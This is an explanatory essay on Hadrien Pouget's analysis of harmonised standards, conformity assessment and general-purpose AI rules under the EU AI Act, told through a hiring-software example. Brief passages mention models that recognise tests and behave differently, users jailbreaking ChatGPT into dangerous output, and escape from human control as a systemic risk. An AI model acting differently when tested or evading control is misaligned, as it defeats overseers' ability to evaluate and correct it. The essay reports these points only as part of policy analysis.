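# Hadrien Pouget on Harmonised Standards and Product Safety Regulation in the EU AI Act

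## How EU product law relies on technical standards, and Pouget's 2022 guides to it

Hadrien Pouget is an AI policy researcher known for his work on the role of technical standards in the European Union's AI Act, particularly whether they can do what the Act relies on them to do. He trained as a computer scientist at Oxford and worked there as a research assistant, publishing papers on how to test machine learning systems, according to his profile at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He joined that think tank's Technology and International Affairs Program as a visiting analyst, became an associate fellow, and later moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to an early biography at Lawfare, a law and security publication, he was particularly interested in the difficulties facing people who set AI standards.

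The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems are either used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, or part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act states most of those requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, which private organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

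In December 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Pouget wrote two guides to it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In the first, *Institutional Context* (2022), he argued that the Act "remains fundamentally a piece of EU legislation". He thought it borrows so much from common EU frameworks that readers who do not know them will struggle to tell what is new in it. The second, *Standard Setting* (2022), explained how the standards are made. According to its original summary, they turn "at times vague essential requirements into concrete technical requirements". Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute rewrote this guide in 2025, so its current account of the procedure is theirs.

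### What the law requires, and where it stops

The framework Pouget mainly had in mind is the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the template for product laws that the EU adopted in 2008. Most of its boilerplate is in the EU's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). Parliament and the member states committed politically to using the template, but it does not legally bind later lawmakers, who may depart from it where a sector needs something different.

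Its central idea is a division of labour between lawmakers and engineers. Under Article 3 of the Decision, a product law should set only essential requirements, the broadly worded legal duties that a product must meet before anyone may sell it in the EU, and should express them as results to achieve. Engineers then work out the methods. The Decision's preamble adds that the wording must be precise enough to create binding obligations and must allow someone to assess a product against it "even in the absence of harmonised standards". This second condition is demanding, because it means that a company or a regulator ought to be able to tell from the law alone whether a product complies.

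A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must, under Article 9 of the Act, run a risk management system as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the product's life. It must identify and address the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Pouget took his example of vagueness from this article, observing that the draft called for "suitable" risk management measures without saying what "suitable" meant. The final text calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures instead, which is hardly more exact. The company must also ensure that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and test its software against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the software's purpose.

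Article 9 specifies no metric or threshold. Suppose the software shortlists 30 per cent of the men who apply and 25 per cent of the women. The company could compare those two rates, or it could compare how often the software wrongly rejects qualified men and qualified women. The two measures can conflict, and the article gives no way to choose between them or to decide how large a gap is too large. Article 8 adds only that compliance must take account of the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

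The duty on data is similarly general. Article 10 requires data practices appropriate to the system's purpose, including a search for biases that could lead to discrimination. It does not specify how many years of past hiring decisions are enough, or what to do when those decisions were themselves biased. Two other provisions help a little, though neither sets a limit on how much bias is acceptable. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, summarises Article 42 as presuming that a system meets one paragraph of Article 10 if it was trained on data from the setting in which customers will use it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amended the Act, restates when a provider may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.

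Holtman and Emborg list what a standard could add to Article 9: to whom a risk must be acceptable, who should make that judgement, when to consult the people affected, which techniques suit estimating the remaining risk, and checklists of hazards that any competent practitioner should know. They contrast this with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can test a sample against it. They doubt that AI standards will contain many such numbers, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with settled product types. If they are right, a standard would give the hiring company a procedure and a list of questions, and someone would still have to make a judgement at the end.

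### The legal effect of a standard

The Decision defines a harmonised standard as one that a recognised European standards organisation has adopted at the Commission's request. Pouget's guide uses the term only for standards that already appear in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A standard can be finished, on sale and "harmonised" in the Decision's sense, but it has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Journal.

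Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, if the hiring company follows a cited standard on risk management, regulators and courts must presume that it meets the legal requirements on risk management. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so the company would still have to prove separately that its data were appropriate. Under the Decision's model rules, a member state or the Commission can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Pouget adds that national regulators must also take a product off the market if it complies with the law but turns out to be too dangerous.

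Even with those limits, the effect is strong enough to raise a constitutional question. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. A complainant to the European Ombudsman has relied on that ruling to argue that the writing of AI standards must respect the rule of law, and that the public should know the affiliations of the experts who draft them.

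No company has to use a harmonised standard. Pouget thought that few would refuse, because working in the "grey area" outside the standards is often not worth the trouble. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, also expected the presumption to give companies a heavy incentive to follow them. A company that does refuse is legally required to show that it meets the essential requirement itself, by whatever means. Pouget's guide says instead that the company must usually prove its own solution to be at least equivalent to the standard. That may well describe how regulators behave, but Article 40 contains no such test. The hiring company would have to build its own case for what counts as an acceptable risk and hope that the regulator agrees.

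The equivalence test does appear in Article 41, where it applies to common specifications, technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its solution is "at least equivalent". Pouget's guide, working from the drafts, presented them as a substitute for cases in which harmonised standards do not exist. The final Act is stricter. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that does not adequately address fundamental rights or does not comply with the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the same requirement, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. The standards organisations missed their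 first deadline, in April 2025, but lateness alone does not allow the Commission to adopt common specifications. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

### Who checks the product

Before a product can be sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The Decision lets lawmakers choose among procedures that range from lenient to stringent. It allows the assessment to be done by the manufacturer, a public authority, or a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has approved to carry out third-party assessments.

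Article 43 of the Act requires only a lenient form of assessment for hiring software, called "internal control", which involves no notified body. Under Annex VI, the company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and in doing so takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance.

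Standards matter more for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either check its own system or go to a notified body. If no standards or common specifications exist, or the provider has not followed them in full, it must go to a notified body, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation. AI inside a regulated product is checked under that product's own law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. The Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements.

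The consequences of a missing standard therefore depend on what the system is used for. A maker of face recognition loses the right to assess itself, while the hiring company keeps that right but must decide for itself what "appropriate" means before certifying that it has achieved it. The Commission could change this, since Article 43 empowers it to require outside assessment for hiring and most other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

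After sale, the market surveillance authorities take over. These are the national regulators that can remove non-compliant products. The Act gives them access to documentation and data sets, and under certain conditions to source code. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office does this job for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. The Act has separate rules for such models. If the developer of one sold the hiring software itself, it would answer to the AI Office. None of these duties binds the hiring company yet, because the same amendments moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One stated reason for the delay was that the standards were late.

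### From request to citation

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI Act's standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Holtman and Emborg divide the procedure into six steps.

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, the European Commission's formal order naming the subjects to cover and a deadline. The Commission negotiates the text with the standards organisations and other interested parties, and representatives of EU governments must approve it. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt they can deliver on time. The request for the AI Act covers the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, along with quality management and conformity assessment.

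In the second step, working groups of technical experts appointed by the national standards bodies draft the standard. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who must keep the contents of working drafts confidential. The experts usually start from existing international standards, partly because world trade rules discourage using technical standards as trade barriers. A draft moves on when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus.

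At the third step, the enquiry, the national standards bodies vote on the complete draft and send in comments, which often contradict one another. The working group can look for a compromise, delete the disputed passage, or reject a comment and risk losing that country's vote later. Deleting the passage lets the draft proceed, but the finished standard may then not cover everything the Commission asked for, in which case the presumption of conformity also covers less. At the fourth step, the national bodies hold a formal vote. If they reject the text, it may go back for another round of drafting. Only small edits are possible after approval.

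CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually for a fee. In the sixth and last step, the Commission assesses the standard against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission also comments on drafts, so CEN and CENELEC can anticipate its assessment.

Only the national standards bodies vote, each on behalf of a committee in its own country. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups can join these committees, typically for a fee. European associations of consumers, trade unions and small businesses may comment and take part without joining one. The Commission has no vote on the text, but it can decline to cite the finished standard. The European Parliament helped write the word "appropriate" into the Act but has no formal part in the six steps that give the word its technical meaning.

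## 2023 to 2024: Pouget's case that AI standards were missing and hard to write

Pouget's next piece asked whether engineers could give words like "appropriate" a workable technical meaning at all. In *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* (2023), which Lawfare published on 12 January, he argued that creating technical standards for AI "may well be an impossibility". His target was neural networks, the systems behind most recent advances in AI, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The argument runs roughly as follows:

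1. A harmonised standard must offer an "objectively verifiable" way of meeting the Act's requirements.
2. Nobody knows how to build neural networks that reliably respect people's safety and fundamental rights.
3. Nobody knows how to test neural networks fully enough to find out whether they do.
4. Nobody can explain their decisions well enough for human supervisors to make up for the missing tests.
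5. Therefore, standards for high-risk uses will either rely on imperfect tests and let dangerous systems through, or set a bar so high that it excludes many neural networks.

Pouget's first premise is that EU procedure requires a standard to be objectively verifiable. Consultants hired from Ernst & Young check this before the standard becomes harmonised. He thought this ruled out the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose draft framework for AI risks was too abstract to act on directly.

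He supported the second and third premises with examples. Some image classifiers had learned to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it. Others relied on pixel patterns that people cannot see, which researchers discovered only when they thought to test for them. Users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although its developers had tried to prevent this. On explanations, he cited a 2020 study of LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining individual decisions, which showed that people could abuse them to make an untrustworthy model look reliable.

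Pouget wrote that engineers had no adequate best practices or tests to follow, but he conceded that evaluation methods existed and were "largely imperfect". Tests for other products are imperfect too, so his conclusion depends on the further claim that AI tests are too flawed for high-risk uses. He supported that claim with examples and expert opinion but no measurement. He accepted that imperfect tools might be enough for narrow, low-risk applications if standards were written for each application. He also thought that monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would help to weed out bad systems.

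The examples are now old, but the premise about testing has held up well for the most general systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that computer scientists still cannot give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. In one study the report describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored almost the same on standard tests as more reliable ones.

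In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues called AI auditing "still immature" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They also said that some models can now recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem Pouget's article does not mention. Both assessments concern general-purpose AI, however, and the second expressly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so they are much weaker evidence about a program that only ranks job applications.

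### Three possible outcomes

Pouget expected one of three things to happen. The first was that the standards organisations would write weak standards based on existing, flawed tests, and dangerous systems would reach the market with a presumption of conformity. He thought this might be the most likely outcome if the EU left the work entirely to bodies with large industry interests.

In the second, the standards would be unhelpful or unfinished. The consultants might keep rejecting drafts, or the Act might come into force before the standards were ready. The Commission could then write its own rules. Otherwise, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities would have to decide case by case, which Pouget expected to be slow, expensive and inconsistent.

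In the third, the EU would accept that some complex systems cannot meet the essential requirements, and would keep them off the market. Developers would have to use simpler AI until researchers understood neural networks better, or convince regulators that their system cleared a high bar. Pouget did not think this would necessarily be bad. He argued that if a system fails to meet minimum expectations, the system should change rather than the expectations.

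The final Act makes this third outcome harder to reach than he suggested. Because the Act ties compliance to the state of the art, a company can argue that it has done everything current methods allow. A regulator could answer, also with support in the text, that the remaining risk must still be acceptable even if the company has done its best.

In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2023) called the article "terrific" and added her own concern that companies too often use standards to capture regulation. She still expected that "probably something good will come out" of the EU's work, because she thought highly of Sebastian Hallensleben, who was in charge of it. That reason for optimism does not challenge Pouget's technical premises.

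### Risk assessment, from injuries to rights

In March 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act, Pouget published *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* with Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on software quality and medical device regulation. The paper (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares AI standards with those of older industries. It is more practical than Pouget's work in 2023, concentrating on what the standards lacked, and does not repeat his suggestion that neural networks might have to stay off the market. Its three parts cover risk assessment, risk mitigation and general-purpose models.

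In established industries, manufacturers assess risk by grading each hazard for severity and likelihood. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, the severity grades are negligible (no injury, or temporary discomfort), moderate (a minor injury that needs treatment) and significant (serious injury, permanent impairment or death). The likelihood grades are unlikely, possible (a few times in the system's lifetime) and very likely. Each combination of grades corresponds to a square in a grid, and the manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk determines which squares require action.

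Suppose that software for people with diabetes sometimes recommends too much insulin. The severity is significant because an overdose can kill. If tests suggest that this will happen a few times in the product's lifetime, the likelihood is "possible", and the risk would be unacceptable under a sensible policy. The manufacturer adds a hard limit on the dose, repeats the tests and finds that an overdose is now unlikely. It must then show that its measures match the state of the art and that the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Clinical studies can provide evidence of both the benefits and the risk.

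The hiring software from the previous section shortlists 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. If the gap is due to discrimination, it is a harm that the severity scale does not cover. Read literally, the scale would class it as negligible, since a woman who loses an interview suffers no injury. A better scale would have to rank a lost interview against other harms, such as a breach of privacy, and someone would have to decide whether to grade the harm to one applicant or to women as a group.

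The likelihood depends on the same decision. If the hazard is that the software puts women as a group at a disadvantage, it is very likely, because it occurs in every round of hiring. If the hazard is that an individual woman loses a place she would have had if women were selected at the same rate as men, it affects about five women in a hundred. The same software can therefore be placed in different squares, and the method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Weighing benefits against risks is at least as hard, because the employer saves the time and the applicants bear the risk.

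Pouget and Zuhdi pointed out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights. Courts normally decide how serious a violation is and which trade-offs are acceptable, and their answers vary between EU countries. Existing risk management standards require companies to document consequences and set criteria for acceptable risk, but give little guidance on how to do either. CEN and CENELEC's standard setters were reluctant to provide that guidance because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups also wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process.

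Pouget and his co-author therefore recommended that the Commission itself issue guidelines or common specifications for assessing risks to fundamental rights. It could define levels of severity for different rights and set thresholds together with civil society. They suggested that for software that evaluates people for jobs, a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups might trigger further investigation. The threshold might be much lower for access to medical services.

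Even a rule this simple needs careful wording. In the shortlisting example above, the women's rate is about 17 per cent lower than the men's, the men's rate is 20 per cent higher than the women's, and the gap is five percentage points. Whether the software triggers an investigation depends on which of these figures the Commission means. With only a hundred applicants of each sex, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, which may be why the rule includes the word "consistent".

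Gornet and Maxwell (2024) make a more basic objection to numbers of this kind in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. They argue that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and need a judge to determine them. A threshold for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and companies could use it to claim that their systems were "fair enough". Even the choice of formula can hide a value judgement. If a face recognition test averages error rates across groups, a system that does very badly on one group and excellently on the others can score the same as one that does reasonably well on everyone.

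This is a strong objection to thresholds set by private standards bodies, and Pouget and Zuhdi largely avoided it by turning to the Commission. A threshold that only triggers an investigation also does not permit anything by itself. But they left its legal form open. If the Commission put the threshold into common specifications, a company with a disparity of 19 per cent might claim the presumption of conformity. Guidelines would be safer because they would not give the company that presumption.

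Some legal scholars trace the difficulty to the Act's basic design. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. Assessors can examine a product's safety before anyone buys it, but discrimination often depends on how the buyer uses it. For example, hiring software may do little harm if an employer reads every application but a great deal if the employer reads only the shortlist. Kaminski (2026) also examines the consequences of treating AI systems as products instead of bureaucratic processes.

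JTC 21 has so far left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its draft standard on risk management covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft's listing by the German standards body DIN, states that providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

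### What mature standards contain

Manufacturers must reduce the risks they identify, and Pouget and Zuhdi could point to IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, as an example of a detailed standard for doing so. It assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk that a failure would pose, and a table sets out the measures for each level. An engineer who knows the level can look up what to do, and an auditor can check whether the engineer did it. The car and medical device industries have adapted this principle.

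The Commission's own specifications for diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV and SARS-CoV-2, are even more exact. They fix how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, which results to record, and what scores the test must exceed. Pouget and Zuhdi took this as a sign of how much detail the Commission might expect when it asks for "objectively verifiable" requirements.

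Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing comparable for AI. The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. Engineers can divide ordinary software into components, check each one and check that they work together. Pouget and Zuhdi compared ordinary software to an engine, and machine learning systems to the human body. Nobody designs the internal workings of a machine learning system by hand, so engineers must judge it mainly by testing its behaviour, and good results may not carry over to new situations.

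Their main evidence on AI standards came from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed five standards and three sets of certification criteria from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Two experts assessed each document independently and then agreed on a joint rating. They also scored how fully it covered individual requirements of the draft Act, with 1 meaning complete coverage at the best level of detail.

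According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the review found that all eight documents had middling or poor "maturity and level of detail", and that checking compliance with almost all of them would be difficult. The review itself is more positive in tone. It describes IEEE 7000, a standard for ethical design, as mature and already in use, and gives it 0.56 for risk management. A draft standard on bias received 0.60 for data but only 0.12 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the reviewers wanted it to give more guidance on choosing metrics and thresholds. Several documents were unfinished, and many predated the Commission's proposal for the Act. The review is good evidence that suitable standards did not exist in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could write them.

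IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency, defines five measurable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and auditors. Pouget and Zuhdi objected that it does not link these levels to risk, so the hiring company would not know which level it needed. One requirement is a function that gives the user "a brief and immediate explanation" of what the system has just done. The company could add a button that displays "insufficient experience", and an auditor could confirm that the button works, but neither would know from this whether lack of experience was the real reason for the rejection.

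Soler Garrido and colleagues shared this concern, noting that explanations from current techniques may not reflect how a system reached its decision, but they did not think the Act requires every high-risk system to be explainable. Good documentation, a suitable interface and well-calibrated confidence scores can also help a person supervise a system. This weakens the fourth premise of the 2023 argument, since human oversight may be possible without a full explanation. The difficulty remains, however, because Soler Garrido and colleagues also thought that a trustworthy explanation might be among the best ways to help a supervisor decide when to overrule the system.

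### Standards for process instead of performance

Even if nobody can specify how well a system must perform, a standard can set out procedures for the company to follow. Gornet and Maxwell favour this kind of standard, which could cover how to run a risk management system, who in the company may take which decisions, how to measure different kinds of fairness and what to disclose. Regulators and judges would then decide whether the results are acceptable.

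This is the best reply to Pouget's 2023 argument, because an auditor can objectively verify a process even where fairness can't be objectively verified. For example, an auditor can establish that the hiring company measured its error rates for men and women, recorded them and had a named manager review them. Standards could therefore require such steps without being either weak or prohibitive. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) have tried to develop this approach systematically by breaking the Act's requirements into smaller ones and matching them with concrete checks.

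Pouget had anticipated part of this reply. He valued documentation and monitoring, but warned that they might create "a false sense of confidence". A company can follow every step of a process and still sell software that discriminates, and if the process is in a cited standard, the software will also have a presumption of conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not amount to compliance with the Act, because the standard contains no technical specification for individual systems.

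Process standards may also merely restate the law. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts to conclude that standards bodies were "playing it safe", keeping their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. She proposed writing standards for specific uses instead. In 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi had similarly advised that each standard state which technologies and uses it covers, and that each sector adapt the general standards to its needs. For example, an explanation is important when software rejects a job applicant, but a doctor in an emergency may have no time to read one.

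Their last recommendation for high-risk systems was that the EU invest in AI experts for its market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, who would have to rely on their judgement where the standards remained vague. Relying on judgement had some precedent. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark in Europe, although no standards covered medical AI. More than half were for radiology. Regulators were comfortable with them because most had a narrow purpose and well-defined training data.

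Reading medical scans is hardly a low-risk use, so the exception Pouget allowed in 2023 for narrow, low-risk applications was probably too small. A narrow purpose seems to have mattered more than low stakes. But the CE mark does not prove that the scan-reading devices were safe. Gornet and Maxwell recall breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark and were seriously defective. Expert assessors would also do less for job applicants than for patients, because the company that makes hiring software certifies it itself, and a regulator may not see the software until employers are using it.

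## 2023 to 2026: whether product safety rules suit general-purpose AI

On 18 November 2023, shortly before the last scheduled round of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. The Act now calls these general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish a data sheet on each model, with no sanctions unless a company broke the code repeatedly. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risks come from how people apply it.

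This argument fits product law quite well. A regulator judges hiring software by what its maker intends it to do, and a model on its own has no such intended use. Meyer explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) that the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Meyer also suspected that the governments had domestic motives. Germany was championing a local developer, Aleph Alpha, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was leading the lobbying for France's Mistral.

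### Pouget's commentary and the December deal

Pouget had described these worries in *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (2023) on 1 November, before the joint paper appeared. Some member states feared that if the EU regulated alone, it would hold back its own young industry and favour American companies. They suspected that the big American developers who called for stricter rules wanted to entrench their lead, and they doubted that the US government would ever restrict its own companies.

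To Pouget, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 seemed to answer that last doubt. It required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety to give the government their safety test results before release, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). Pouget thought that American companies' earlier voluntary commitments had been "cold comfort" to Europeans, whereas the order was a move towards enforceable requirements. He also pointed out that Biden could act only within existing powers, and that new legislation from Congress remained crucial. The order did not reassure the EU's three largest economies, which issued a joint paper nineteen days later.

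He also suggested that the negotiators could set the legal structure in the Act and leave the details to delegated or implementing acts, which the Commission adopts after a law has passed. This would let the rules change with the technology, but the Commission would then make important decisions instead of the negotiators. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

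The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, and the Parliament largely got what it wanted. Its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the duties for all GPAI models: technical documentation, compliance with copyright law, and a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Agence Europe reported that the codes France, Germany and Italy had wanted would only supplement the binding rules, by helping companies comply with them.

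The deal identified models with systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train them, and set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Pouget had suggested borrowing definitions from Biden's order, which also had a computing threshold. But the order's threshold was ten times higher, as two American law professors, Kaminski and Selbst, note in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2025 had found about 20 models above the EU's threshold and only one above Biden's.

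The final Act partly follows Pouget's advice on delegation. The Commission can change the computing threshold and the documentation requirements itself. Under Article 56, it could also have set common rules by implementing act if no adequate code of practice had been ready by August 2025. A code was ready, and most of the detail is now in that voluntary code, an approach Pouget had not proposed.

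President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Act was already in force by then, so the EU had to apply its GPAI rules without the partner Pouget had hoped for. His caveat about Congress mattered more than the reassurance. The EU still wants a partner, however. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Trump's party lost the November 2026 midterm elections.

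### One model, two uses

In their March 2024 paper, Pouget and Zuhdi started from much the same fact as the three governments, that a model's risks depend on its use. They concluded that GPAI models are especially hard for product safety standards to handle, and gave three reasons.

One difficulty is that general-purpose AI models have no intended purpose, or only a very general one. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a text, but it is almost impossible to tell from this what people will use it for. Conventional risk management standards assume a specific intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

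Suppose one company uses a model to advise people with diabetes, and another uses the same model to interview job applicants. The medical company can run the model on past cases and compare its advice with what specialists recommended. The hiring company needs to know whether the model scores equally good answers the same even if one applicant has a foreign accent or took five years off to raise children. A model could pass one test and fail the other. The same flaw can also be more serious in one use than in the other. Inventing a plausible number is dangerous when the model is recommending an insulin dose, but only a nuisance when it is telling an applicant how long the lunch break is.

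The model's developer cannot place these hazards in a risk matrix without knowing about the diabetes service or the interviews. Pouget and Zuhdi observed that discussion had therefore turned to generic risks, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data from the training material. They doubted that anyone could turn such concerns into reliable, verifiable practices without more concrete scenarios.

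General-purpose models are also harder to test than other AI. Their training data include books, code, websites, images, audio and video, too much for anyone to scrutinise properly. Similar inputs can produce very different outputs, and the models produce false but confidently worded statements. The 240 medical devices that received the CE mark without AI standards were easier to judge. An assessor can test a device that analyses scans on a few thousand scans of the kind it will be used for and count its errors, but no comparable sample covers everything that people might type into a chatbot.

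Their remaining reason concerns the "state of the art", which the Act uses to measure what developers must do. Leading companies published their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Pouget and Zuhdi saw no consensus in them. The Commission had explained that "state of the art" refers to well-established techniques rather than the latest experimental research. Pouget and Zuhdi asked whether any established technique could reduce the risks enough. If none could, a developer might meet the legal test with weak safeguards because the stronger ones were still experimental.

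### Building on someone else's model

The three governments would have put the legal burden on whoever applies a model. Pouget and Zuhdi's paper gives a good reason why that would not have been enough. Existing safety standards assume that one developer controls the data, the design and the testing. The hiring company that builds on GPT-4 controls none of these for the underlying model. It can fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples, but Pouget and Zuhdi were unsure how far this could correct existing bias or unreliability.

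They proposed standards for both model developers and the downstream companies that use their models. Developers would all follow the same transparency requirements, covering training data, possible biases and measured performance. Downstream companies would get guidelines for evaluating a model before using it in a high-risk product.

The precedent was IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. A manufacturer that puts off-the-shelf or open-source software into a device must assess its safety, starting with the developer's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and tests. The company advising people with diabetes would look for the model's results on medical questions and, if there were none, test the model itself. The comparison is limited because a manufacturer can check an ordinary database against its developer's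 specification, whereas developers of GPAI models usually make no commitments about how their models will answer questions about insulin.

The Act contains a version of the transparency proposal. Under Article 53, model developers must give downstream companies enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty does not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A start-up that builds on a small open model gets the model and public information on its architecture and use, but may have to identify the model's limitations itself. If the product were a medical device, IEC 62304 would at least require the start-up to do this.

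Kaminski and Selbst point out that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A company that did this for hiring would owe all the duties on risk management, data and testing, even for flaws it did not create, so good documentation of the original system would be very valuable to it.

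### A chapter based on capability

The EU put the GPAI rules in a separate chapter. The European Commission explains that the classification of high-risk systems depends on their intended purpose, "in line with the existing EU product safety legislation". The classification of GPAI models depends on what they can do. A model that meets the computing threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer can try to show that it is not, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

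This avoids part of the problem of purpose. The Commission's examples of systemic risk are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. These are concrete enough to test without knowing who will buy the model. For instance, an evaluator can test whether the model helps a novice break into a computer network. Evaluators can therefore use misuse scenarios to decide some of what to test, as they would use the intended purpose of an ordinary product. These scenarios do not help much with assessing a model's use in job interviews, which the Act leaves to the rules on high-risk systems.

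The difficulties with testing and the state of the art remain. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but there is no harmonised standard for these models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for an expert workshop shows that the AI Office is still gathering advice on how to evaluate them.

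### The code of practice and its legal effect

For now, a code of practice takes the place of standards. Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 stakeholders taking part. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code on 1 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Pouget and Zuhdi had estimated that a standard usually takes about three years to write and that updates often take more than five, and had suggested technical reports as a quicker option.

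For example, the code requires developers of models with systemic risk to assign four responsibilities for managing those risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist, because it found that the rule on assigning responsibilities needed clarification. An auditor could use the checklist to establish who holds each role but not whether the model is safe, a limitation shared by the process standards for high-risk systems.

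Under Articles 53 and 55, developers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only complying with such a standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this presumption as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. Following the code gives a developer good evidence of compliance but does not shift that burden.

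The gap may be narrower in practice, because the Commission enforces the rules and has already declared the code adequate. It would find it awkward to fine a company for following the code. Developers also have a strong reason to sign, because those that reject the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

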